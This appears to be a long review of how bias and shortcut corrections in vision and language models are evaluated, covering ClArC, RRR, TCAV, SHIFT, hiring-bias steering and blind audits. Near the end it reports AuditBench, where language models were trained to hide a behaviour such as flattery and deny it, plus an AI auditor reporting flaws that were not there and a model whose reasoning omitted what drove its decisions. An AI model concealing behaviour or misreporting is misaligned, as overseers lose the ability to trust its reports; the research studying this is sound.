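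Researchers can't tell how much a result depends on which ten minority images a dataset contains by changing only the random seed. With a large dataset, they can redraw those images too. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, so researchers could repeat an experiment with many different sets of ten and report how much the ranking of the methods changes.

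## Measuring what the correction changed

Researchers usually judge a corrected model by three kinds of measure: its accuracy with and without the artifact, the share of an attribution map that falls on the artifact, and the model's sensitivity to the activation direction that represents the artifact. These measures often give conflicting results, and the last two can improve while the model still relies on the artifact.

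### Accuracy with and without the artifact

Accuracy on a poisoned test set is the most direct measure, because it depends only on the model's answers. If accuracy rises, the artifact misleads the model less often. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such a test mainly confirms that the model avoids a known shortcut, and that the features it uses instead may be spurious too.

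Overall accuracy can also hide the bias. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues tested a model on heart recordings with 23 possible diagnoses, after planting a burst of constant signal in recordings with one diagnosis. The false positive rate for that diagnosis rose from 0 per cent on clean recordings to 43 per cent on poisoned ones, while overall accuracy fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. RRR reduced the false positive rate to 32 per cent, RR-ClArC to 9 and P-ClArC to 2, while overall accuracy changed by at most two points.

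Clean accuracy has the same weakness. When Dreyer and colleagues used P-ClArC to remove a timestamp from VGG-16's activations, accuracy over all 1,000 ImageNet classes fell by only 0.4 points, but it fell much further for classes such as "digital clock", which depend on similar features. Checking the classes that resemble the artifact therefore makes this damage easier to find.

### Relevance on the artifact

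Artifact relevance is the share of an attribution map's total score that falls inside a mask of the artifact. It requires a mask, so researchers cannot calculate it for a change in brightness.

A high share does not prove that the model treats the artifact as evidence for a class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a label y and a nuisance x₂, such as lighting, are independent, and the only other feature is x₁ = y − x₂. The best model calculates x₁ + x₂, which equals y. It needs x₂ to cancel the lighting in x₁, although x₂ alone contains no information about the label. In linear models like this one, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient methods give x₂ a score because the model gives it a weight. Similarly, a model could use a ruler's markings to judge the size of a lesion, in which case some relevance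 on the ruler would be harmless.

### The TCAV score

TCAV measures how often a small step along a concept direction raises the model's output. With v for the direction, a(x) for the activations of image x and h for the rest of the network, the score is the share of images with the artifact for which

∇_a h(a(x)) · v > 0

A score of 0.5 means the step raises the output as often as it lowers it. Researchers therefore often report the score's distance from 0.5, where a distance of 0 is best and 0.5 is worst.

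The score uses only the sign of each response. If the output rises by 5 for half the images and falls by 5 for the other half, the distance is 0, even though the model is highly sensitive. A rise of only 0.001 for every image gives a distance of 0.5, even though the output barely changes.

Dreyer and colleagues corrected ResNet-18 for the link between shirt collars, a natural artifact, and dark hair. RR-ClArC and A-ClArC ended up almost equally far from 0.5, with distances of 0.11 and 0.12, but accuracy on portraits with collars was 75.3 per cent for RR-ClArC and 62.9 per cent for A-ClArC. RRR reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, but its distance of 0.42 was worse than the uncorrected model's 0.29.

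### The three measures side by side

Pahde and colleagues report all three measures for planted artifacts. The table shows their results for ResNet50. Each cell lists values for the black microscope circle on skin images, the timestamp on images of the digestive tract, and the extra brightness on chest X-rays, in that order. Accuracy and relevance are percentages.

| Correction | Clean accuracy | Poisoned accuracy | Artifact relevance | TCAV, distance from 0.5 |
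|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 97 / 81 | 28 / 62 / 44 | 55 / 51 / – | 0.17 / 0.30 / 0.33 |
| RRR | 84 / 97 / – | 51 / 82 / – | 53 / 45 / – | 0.19 / 0.30 / – |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 97 / 82 | 76 / 96 / 79 | 42 / 34 / – | 0.00 / 0.07 / 0.00 |
| P-ClArC | 82 / 83 / 72 | 59 / 92 / 76 | 44 / 18 / – | 0.07 / 0.11 / 0.30 |
| R-ClArC | 87 / 97 / 81 | 60 / 92 / 76 | 42 / 19 / – | 0.07 / 0.11 / 0.30 |

RRR raised poisoned accuracy by 23 points for the circle and 20 for the timestamp, but TCAV did not improve for either. On the brightened X-rays, TCAV suggests that RR-ClArC removed the bias completely and P-ClArC hardly changed it, yet their poisoned accuracies were only 3 points apart. Artifact relevance is no better at ranking the methods. For the timestamp, P-ClArC had the lowest artifact relevance, but RR-ClArC had the highest poisoned accuracy.

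P-ClArC did not maintain high clean accuracy, although Pahde and colleagues write that all the methods did. It lost 14 points on the timestamp data and 9 on the X-rays. With VGG16 and the black circle, its clean accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent.

All these results are for planted artifacts. The same study finds and labels natural ones, including rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, but does not measure how well the methods correct them.

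### Scoring a method with its own direction

RR-ClArC's good TCAV scores are weak evidence, because the method trains the model to produce them. Its penalty is the square of ∇_a h(a(x)) · v, and TCAV measures how often the same quantity is positive. If training pushes this quantity towards zero, its sign becomes close to random and the score approaches 0.5. This would happen with any direction v, including one unrelated to the artifact.

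Pahde and colleagues' results for a vision transformer show how misleading low sensitivity can be. For this network, they reported the size of the sensitivity but not its sign. RR-ClArC reduced it to 0.00 for all three artifacts, but poisoned accuracy rose only from 27 to 31 per cent for the circle and from 25 to 31 per cent for brightness, and stayed at 42 per cent for the timestamp. Clean accuracy was at least 80 per cent throughout. RRR left sensitivities of 0.24 for the circle and 0.14 for the timestamp, but raised poisoned accuracy to 59 and 54 per cent. The CAVs may have missed much of the artifacts' effect, or the response to a tiny step may have been a poor guide to the effect of a whole artifact.

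For P-ClArC, zero sensitivity follows from the formula a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z), where v has length 1. Let g be the gradient of the remaining layers at a′. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original activations is (I − v vᵀ)g, and its component along v is

vᵀ(I − v vᵀ)g = vᵀg − (vᵀv)(vᵀg) = 0

The result is zero whether or not v represents the artifact, because vᵀv = 1. For example, suppose the output is 2a₁ + 3a₂ and the CAV is (1, 0), but a ruler shifts the activations by (0.8, 0.6). Before the correction, the ruler adds 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 to the output. P-ClArC holds a₁ constant, so the sensitivity along v is zero, but the ruler still adds 1.8, more than half of its original effect.

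The published scores must therefore have been measured after the projection. Pahde and colleagues report sensitivities of 0.42, 0.04 and 0.16 for P-ClArC in the vision transformer, which would be impossible before the projection. So would the TCAV score of 1.00 that Dreyer and colleagues report for P-ClArC on skin images with ResNet-18, which means that the sensitivity was positive for every image. Neither paper's formula specifies where the sensitivity is measured. After the projection, the gradient describes how the remaining layers would respond to a movement along v, but the projection prevents any such movement. TCAV is therefore uninformative for P-ClArC whether it is measured before or after the projection.

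RRR has a similar problem when researchers use the same masks for training and for measuring artifact relevance. The training penalty and the metric are less closely linked, since RRR penalises gradients and Pahde and colleagues measured relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation. RRR barely reduced relevance on the circle with ResNet50, from 55 to 53 per cent, but reduced it from 45 to 5 per cent with VGG16.

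In a more independent test, RRR used heatmaps computed from a CAV as masks, and the exact masks were used only for scoring. With VGG16, relevance on the circle still fell to 9 per cent, and poisoned accuracy reached 70 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when RRR trained with exact masks. With ResNet50, replacing the exact masks with heatmaps lowered poisoned accuracy from 51 to 44 per cent.

### Collateral damage

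Bareeva and colleagues compared P-ClArC and R-ClArC on two classes of bird from FunnyBirds to measure how much of P-ClArC's damage to clean images R-ClArC can prevent. They put a green box in a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so every training image with the box was labelled class 1. In this table, R-ClArC corrects an image only if the model predicts class 1 and a detector finds the box. All values are in per cent.

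| Network | Correction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with box | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 98.8 | 12.1 | 28.6 |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 40.1 | 100.0 | 17.9 |
| ResNet-18 | R-ClArC | 97.6 | 97.0 | 18.4 |
| VGG16 | none | 98.8 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| VGG16 | P-ClArC | 59.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG16 | R-ClArC | 98.8 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | none | 99.4 | 6.1 | 37.0 |
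| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 91.6 | 3.0 | 24.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | R-ClArC | 99.4 | 6.1 | 24.9 |

After correction with P-ClArC, ResNet-18 scored perfectly on images with the box, but this does not show that the correction worked. On clean images, its accuracy was 40.1 per cent and its F1 was 28.6 per cent, exactly what it would score by answering "class 0" every time. VGG16's scores after the correction match those of a model that always answers "class 1". Artifact relevance improved in both models, although neither could still distinguish the birds.

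R-ClArC worked well in ResNet-18. In the other two networks it preserved clean accuracy but did not change accuracy on images with the box. In VGG16, for example, this happened because the rule selects only images that the model already assigns to class 1, and the model still predicts class 1 after the projection. Yet artifact relevance halved, from 22.7 to 11.3 per cent, so someone relying on that measure would have wrongly concluded that the correction worked.

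In a second experiment with ten classes, Bareeva and colleagues placed up to ten different background objects in half the training images of one class. Suppressing all ten directions with P-ClArC cut clean accuracy from 93.3 to 3.6 per cent in ResNet-18, from 91.8 to 4.6 in VGG16 and from 86.6 to 10.7 in EfficientNet-B0. With R-ClArC using both conditions, clean accuracy was 93.3, 91.8 and 83.4 per cent, respectively.

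The more artifacts overlap with valid features, the more likely the correction is to damage those features, and small overlaps add up. Removing one artifact direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a valid feature takes away only 9 per cent of the feature's strength, but removing ten such directions, all at right angles to one another, takes away 90 per cent.

For natural artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues used the ISIC2019 skin images and suppressed the directions for band-aids, skin markings and reflections. They measured clean accuracy on images without these artifacts and poisoned accuracy on test images with a pasted-on reflection. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then poisoned accuracy, in per cent.

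| Network | None | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class rule | R-ClArC, class rule and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by between 16 and 34 points. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy of 51.5 per cent understates the damage, because its F1 fell from 82.0 to 8.5 per cent. A model that gives every image the most common of the eight diagnoses would have the same F1.

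The stricter version of R-ClArC kept accuracy on clean images within a point of the original, but it raised accuracy on poisoned images by only 0.2, 7.3 and 5.1 points. Using the class rule alone raised poisoned accuracy by 9.4, 27.6 and 7.8 points, but lowered clean accuracy by up to 6.7 points. Protecting clean images therefore left more of the bias in place, partly because the detector sometimes missed the reflection.

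### Several biases at once

Correcting one bias can also make a model perform worse where a different bias misleads it. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to test for this. Each image shows a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model must tell urban cars from country cars, and the background and the second object each match the correct answer in 95 per cent of the training images.

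Worst-group accuracy is a poor measure here because the worst group is normally the one where both cues are misleading. Li and colleagues therefore measure three gaps. Each gap is the accuracy on data with the training set's proportions minus the accuracy on images where only the background, only the object, or both are misleading. They found that many correction methods narrowed one gap while widening another.

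They also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Pasting a similar watermark onto all the test images cut ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. In a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images to reduce its reliance on texture, accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points. The evidence that this training strengthened the shortcut is mixed. The gains imply a test set of 50 cartons, so the 12-point difference between the models is six images, and the restyled model's overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the original.

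In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains how correcting one shortcut can cause errors on a second, even if the second has not grown stronger. In a simple linear model, each feature adds to the correct answer's margin or subtracts from it, and the model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the valid feature contributes 1, the background 3 and a watermark 2. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and the answer is right. After a correction removes the background's influence, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The watermark's weight has not changed, but the background no longer offsets it. When both cues are misleading, the same correction raises the total from −4 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as a correction covers more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups may fall.

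Experiments with real bird photographs on swapped backgrounds, some with a watermark, fit this account. Training on images with randomised backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent.

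The losses were larger when the valid feature was weak. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in small photographs of cats and dogs and corrected for four of them. In the groups where only the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. On UrbanCars, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0 to 71.2 per cent and closed the background gap, but widened the gap for the second object to 16.4 points.

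These shortcuts were planted independently, whereas natural ones often occur together. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a correction method for transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut may reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but leaves the effects of such interactions to further study.

### Independent checks

The simplest way to reduce circularity is to calculate a second CAV from images not used in the correction. This guards against chance errors in the first CAV but not against errors that both share, such as those that arise when the mix of classes differs between images with and without rulers. The new score also has TCAV's other limitations, which is a reason to report the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign.

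Edited image pairs avoid the need for a CAV. Researchers measure how the model's output changes between versions of the same image with and without the artifact. This captures the effect of the whole artifact rather than a tiny step. When there are several biases, counting how often the predicted class changes can miss one because the others can keep the class the same. With eight shortcuts, Alavi's count of changed predictions detected nothing in three of five runs, while the change in the margin between the two classes revealed all eight.

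The edits need a control too, because any large change to an image can affect the model's output. When Alavi used minor pixel changes as the control, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. With placebo edits as the control, it flagged none. For a pasted ruler, a suitable control might be a neutral object of the same size pasted in the same place.

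Failed edits cause the opposite error, because a model can seem insensitive to an artifact that the edit never changed. In Alavi's experiments, image generators often left the background essentially unchanged, and only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted edits switched it to the other type. If the correction involved training on edited images, the test should use different examples of the artifact, such as new rulers, because the model may have learned to ignore only the ones it saw.

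Data from a new site can reveal biases that nobody has listed. Pahde, Dreyer and their colleagues tested their corrected models on held-out images from the collections they had trained on, which share those collections' unlisted biases. At a new site, the corrected model and a copy with the same further training but no correction should classify the same images. Both may lose accuracy because the patients or diagnoses are different, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone. The result also depends on how common the artifact is at the new site. If the new hospital never photographs lesions with rulers, a correction for rulers may show no benefit, but the test can still reveal collateral damage.

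## Testing bias correction in language and vision-language models

The gap between controlled and realistic tests also appears in language models, which learn to predict text, and in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers can set up a controlled test for text by choosing which texts to train on, without inserting anything into them.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

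In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. DFR and Group DRO could not have corrected this classifier, because two of the four groups, female professors and male nurses, were empty.

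The method Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features. Only a few features are active for any one input, and they are often easier to interpret than single neurons. For example, one feature might respond only to female names.

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a language model, here the small Pythia-70M.
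2. Use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the most influential ones. There were 67.
3. Have a person read passages that strongly activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

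The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should agree with the gender label about half the time.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
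| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. But the test was easy, because there was one strong bias and many of the influential features detected gendered names and pronouns. The researchers themselves also judged the features, knowing that the bias was gender. The experiment did not test Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT can remove signals nobody knew about in advance.

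### From a correction method to a benchmark score

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned SHIFT into a score for comparing sparse autoencoders. They start with a biased classifier, zero out a fixed number of the features most associated with the spurious attribute, and measure how much accuracy on the intended label improves. A high score should mean that the autoencoder has isolated the spurious attribute in a few features.

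The score leaves out the human judgement that allowed SHIFT to work without labels for the spurious attribute. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the score, compared results with and without a language model that filtered the features for interpretability. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.81, so skipping the filter changes the comparison between autoencoders only moderately, but neither version tests whether a person would find an unsuspected bias. The SAEBench score also uses stored activations instead of running the language model after the correction, so it does not measure how the model's own answers would change.

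In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, found more basic problems. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With ten features removed, the average score was 0.174, and two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. The score also uses only two datasets.

Chanin tested the score by training 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and constructing a perfect autoencoder from the true directions. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained autoencoders, the rank correlation between the score and the match to the true directions was 0.65 with ten features removed, but it was negative with 50 and −0.64 with 500. The main SAEBench results are based on removing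 20 features.

The score can also fall as an autoencoder improves. The 2024 paper reported that the score rose on average during training, which lasted about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). Chanin trained four autoencoders for 1.5 billion tokens, and with ten features removed, the score declined for two of them. These findings make the score a poor basis for choosing an autoencoder for a correction, though they don't contradict the SHIFT result.

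### Hiring decisions with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares a simple and a more realistic version of the same test. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés of information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They presented each résumé as coming from Black and White candidates and from men and women, changing only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

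These instructions seemed to work with the simple prompt. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means that White candidates had the higher rate. The last column shows the effect of editing the models' activations.

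| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details about Meta, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the same pattern. Their gaps were at most 1.1 points with the simple prompt and 6.6 to 8.9 points with the details about Meta. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text did not remove the bias.

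The gaps in the simple test may be small partly because the four models in the table accepted 86 to 95 per cent of candidates, which left little room for a difference. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o accepted only about 75 per cent in the same test and still had a gap of 1.1 points.

Asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding sometimes helped. With the details about Meta, Gemini's gap almost disappeared, but it returned to about 7 points when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks describe the bias as eliminated without that requirement, but GPT-4o still had a gap of 3.8 points. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but the model never mentioned either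 in its reasoning.

Editing the activations was much more reliable than giving instructions. The researchers calculated a model's average activations for each group on a separate, synthetic set of decision prompts. They took the difference between the averages as the direction, rescaling it so that units with large activations did not dominate. They then applied the same projection as P-ClArC at every layer and every token, but used the midpoint between the two groups as the reference point, because a person's race or gender has no "absent" value. The researchers measured success independently of the direction, by counting the model's decisions on real résumés.

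The paper's abstract reports a remaining bias of less than 2.5 per cent in every case, but this limit applies to averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, editing increased the gender gap in Gemma-3 12B from 3.6 to 5.4 points in favour of women. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

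### Spurious correlations collected from real errors

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations that vision-language models had already learned. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In a typical case, a model might say it is raining in a sunny picture because the picture contains an umbrella.

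For each case, the researchers generated ten images with the spurious feature and ten without it. They kept the case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature. This left 124 correlations.

A model can pass the final filter by chance. One with a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly on any image, with or without the feature, would pass the threshold 13 per cent of the time. With three such independent models, the chance that at least one would pass is about 35 per cent. Some of the 124 correlations may therefore have little effect, though the human review makes this less likely.

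All 15 models tested scored 37.9 per cent or lower on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64.0 and 85.5 per cent. This comparison overstates the effect of the spurious features, because the 124 questions had been selected for GPT-4o's errors and may be harder in other ways. A prompt that warned about spurious features raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent.

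The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives the accuracy of each model in per cent, in that order.

| Fine-tuning data | Original questions with unseen correlations | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Original questions | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Generated images with the spurious feature | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
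| The same images and ordinary questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features. The large loss on ordinary questions suggests that the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer associated with the most prominent feature is always wrong in the generated images. This would improve performance on unseen correlations and reduce it on ordinary questions, which is the pattern in the table. Training on images in which the umbrella sometimes does go with rain would help to distinguish the two explanations.

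### When the bias score depends on the background

A benchmark for social bias can itself contain spurious features. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four widely used collections of photographs with gender labels. They first tested how well a classifier could predict a person's gender from a single other feature of the photograph. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the photograph were 71 to 81 per cent accurate, and those given only the background were 58 to 66 per cent accurate. With lighting alone, accuracy was close to chance in three of the four collections.

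They then altered these properties slightly and measured gender bias again. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference in how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women when asked, for example, whether the person could become a teacher. For CLIP and similar models, which match images with text, the score was the imbalance between men and women in the images retrieved for neutral descriptions.

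Slightly blurring the background changed the bias score by up to 175 per cent for the question-answering models and 43 per cent for the CLIP models. Blacking out 10 per cent of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by an average of 20 per cent. On one collection, hiding objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased. Changing the lighting usually had little effect.

The largest percentages partly reflect small starting values. If a model answered "yes" 1 percentage point more often for men, and blurring changed this to 0.7 points more often for women, the score would change by 170 per cent. Blurring and black boxes may also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to gender. Changing the lighting partly controls for this, but it removes much less information than a black box does. For the question-answering models, the correlation between how well a property predicted gender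 and how much altering it changed the score was only 0.31.

Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting a bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. They also suggest combining the two as bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the average relative change and α is a weight chosen by the user. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a Δ of 10 per cent is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a Δ of 50 per cent. The first model gets the lower combined score only if α is greater than 2, so reporting the two numbers separately is clearer.

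### No mask and no agreed answer

Some lessons from image artifacts apply directly to social bias. Concept directions can represent gender as well as a colour tint, and swapping names on a résumé produces matched pairs much more easily than adding a ruler to a photograph. But a mask is of little use, because it could cover a candidate's name and pronouns while other details still indicate race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small both favoured candidates from two historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. Editing with the directions computed from the synthetic prompts left gaps of 2.1 and 1.0 points in the opposite direction. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so race may not be the only cause of the original gap.

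Collateral damage is also harder to recognise with the résumés because, unlike the biographies, which each have a correct profession, they came with no correct decision about whom to interview. A model that accepted everyone would have no gap. Before editing, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48 per cent of White candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates when the prompt included the details about Meta. After editing, it accepted about 67 per cent of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but equal treatment alone does not explain why both rates rose above the higher original rate. Without independent judgements of the candidates, nobody can tell whether the edited model's decisions were better or just more lenient.

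People can also disagree about what counts as bias. Suppose a model is less likely to recommend people photographed in kitchens for a job, and more of those photographs show women. Hirota and colleagues treat the kitchen's effect as distorting the gender-bias score, which makes sense for isolating the model's response to gender. For someone choosing a model to screen real photographs, the effect is part of the harm, because women would receive fewer recommendations whatever the cause. Blurring the backgrounds in the test would help isolate the response to gender, but it would also hide this harm from the person choosing the model.

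## A procedure for a realistic evaluation

Several published proposals address weaknesses of the usual test. Some measure how well a correction works when its user provides poor information, and others hide the planted problem from whoever has to find it. Together with lessons from earlier experiments, they suggest a procedure that a small team could follow.

### Measures beyond accuracy

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods in which a person corrects the model's explanations. They include RRR, CDEP, RBR (a variant of RRR based on influence functions) and CounterExamples (CE), which adds copies of training images with the artifact replaced by noise. The tests used pictures of digits and clothes with planted grey squares, and ISIC2019, where coloured patches beside some lesions are a natural artifact.

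Their wrong-reason score (WR) is the share of the artifact's area that an attribution map marks as important:

WR = artifact pixels with a score above a threshold / all artifact pixels

WR fell in 49 of 54 combinations of method, dataset and attribution technique, but the size of the fall depended on the technique. On the digits, RRR cut WR from 23.1 to 0.0 per cent when measured with input gradients, which RRR penalises. With LIME, which estimates importance by hiding parts of an image, WR fell only from 59.8 to 32.1 per cent.

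On the skin images, RRR halved WR as measured with input gradients, but no method improved on the uncorrected model's accuracy of 88.4 per cent. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower WR as evidence that the corrections were useful. But their test set excluded all images with patches, so accuracy could not measure whether patches still misled the model.

They also tested how the methods respond to poor masks. This table shows the change in test accuracy on the digits, in percentage points, compared with the uncorrected model:

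| Mask | RRR | CDEP | RBR | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | +19.9 | +18.2 | +20.2 | +20.0 |
| Top half of the square | +19.6 | +17.9 | +17.2 | +6.7 |
| Unrelated region | +3.3 | +17.8 | −22.1 | +0.3 |

CDEP improved the model just as much when the mask covered an unrelated region, so its gain did not come from the information the user supplied. This control is easy to run and could be part of any test of a method that uses masks. CE needed masks that covered each square completely, because otherwise half of the square remained in the images it added.

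RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while CE needed many more. In a final test, the researchers trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data before turning on the correction, since practitioners usually discover a bias after training. All the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered.

A program supplied all these masks, and people might do worse. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 713 people checked boxes that a fictitious model had placed on blurred photographs of faces, and moved the boxes they thought were wrong. Their corrections were generally good, and the order in which right and wrong boxes appeared made little difference. But judging a heatmap of a skin lesion is harder than recognising a face.

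*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they help to correct a model. A simulated user works through the explanations with CFKD, and the score is the share of the gap between the model's original accuracy and 100 per cent that the correction closes. The simulated user is always right, so the score does not account for human error.

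### Blind tests

In a blind test, the people or programs looking for a problem do not know what the experimenters planted. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how patients fare after a stroke. They made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect they had reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only their predictions. A program judged the audit reports by rules the researchers had fixed before the first audit.

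GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and missed only the smallest of the reversals. It also reported problems in 21 of the 24 audits of unflawed models. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 60 per cent failed the test fixed in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, but 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. An evaluation without unflawed models would have missed much of this over-reporting.

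The audit was only partly blind, because the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. The researchers, who knew those kinds, wrote a simple script that found all 24 flaws. Blinding can also fail by accident. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that the query tool's error messages exposed the code that added the flaw, and they fixed this. They did not correct the models, but their design would suit a test of correction methods.

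In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as flattery, and to deny it. An auditing program with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. The tool helped most with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. Most of the benefit disappeared with models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training in denial. The way experimenters plant a problem can therefore determine which tool looks best. Some tools also produced useful evidence that the auditing program failed to use, so evaluators need to test a discovery tool with its intended user. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm about a normal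 model.

### The steps in order

1. State the claim. A method may claim to remove a bias that the user already knows, or to discover biases and remove them. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define the problem formally before they design a method for it. For a ruler, the definition could be that adding one must not change the diagnosis.

2. Choose the biases. Use at least one natural bias, one planted bias at several strengths, and a version of the data without any known bias. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes a way to rank possible natural shortcuts before training, by how useful they are for predicting the label and how easily a model can detect them. It requires labels for each candidate. Magnitude, prevalence and K help to check whether the chosen data resemble those the method is meant for. The unbiased version shows whether a method raises false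 alarms or damages a sound model. For example, *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that it correctly found none in a sentiment task.

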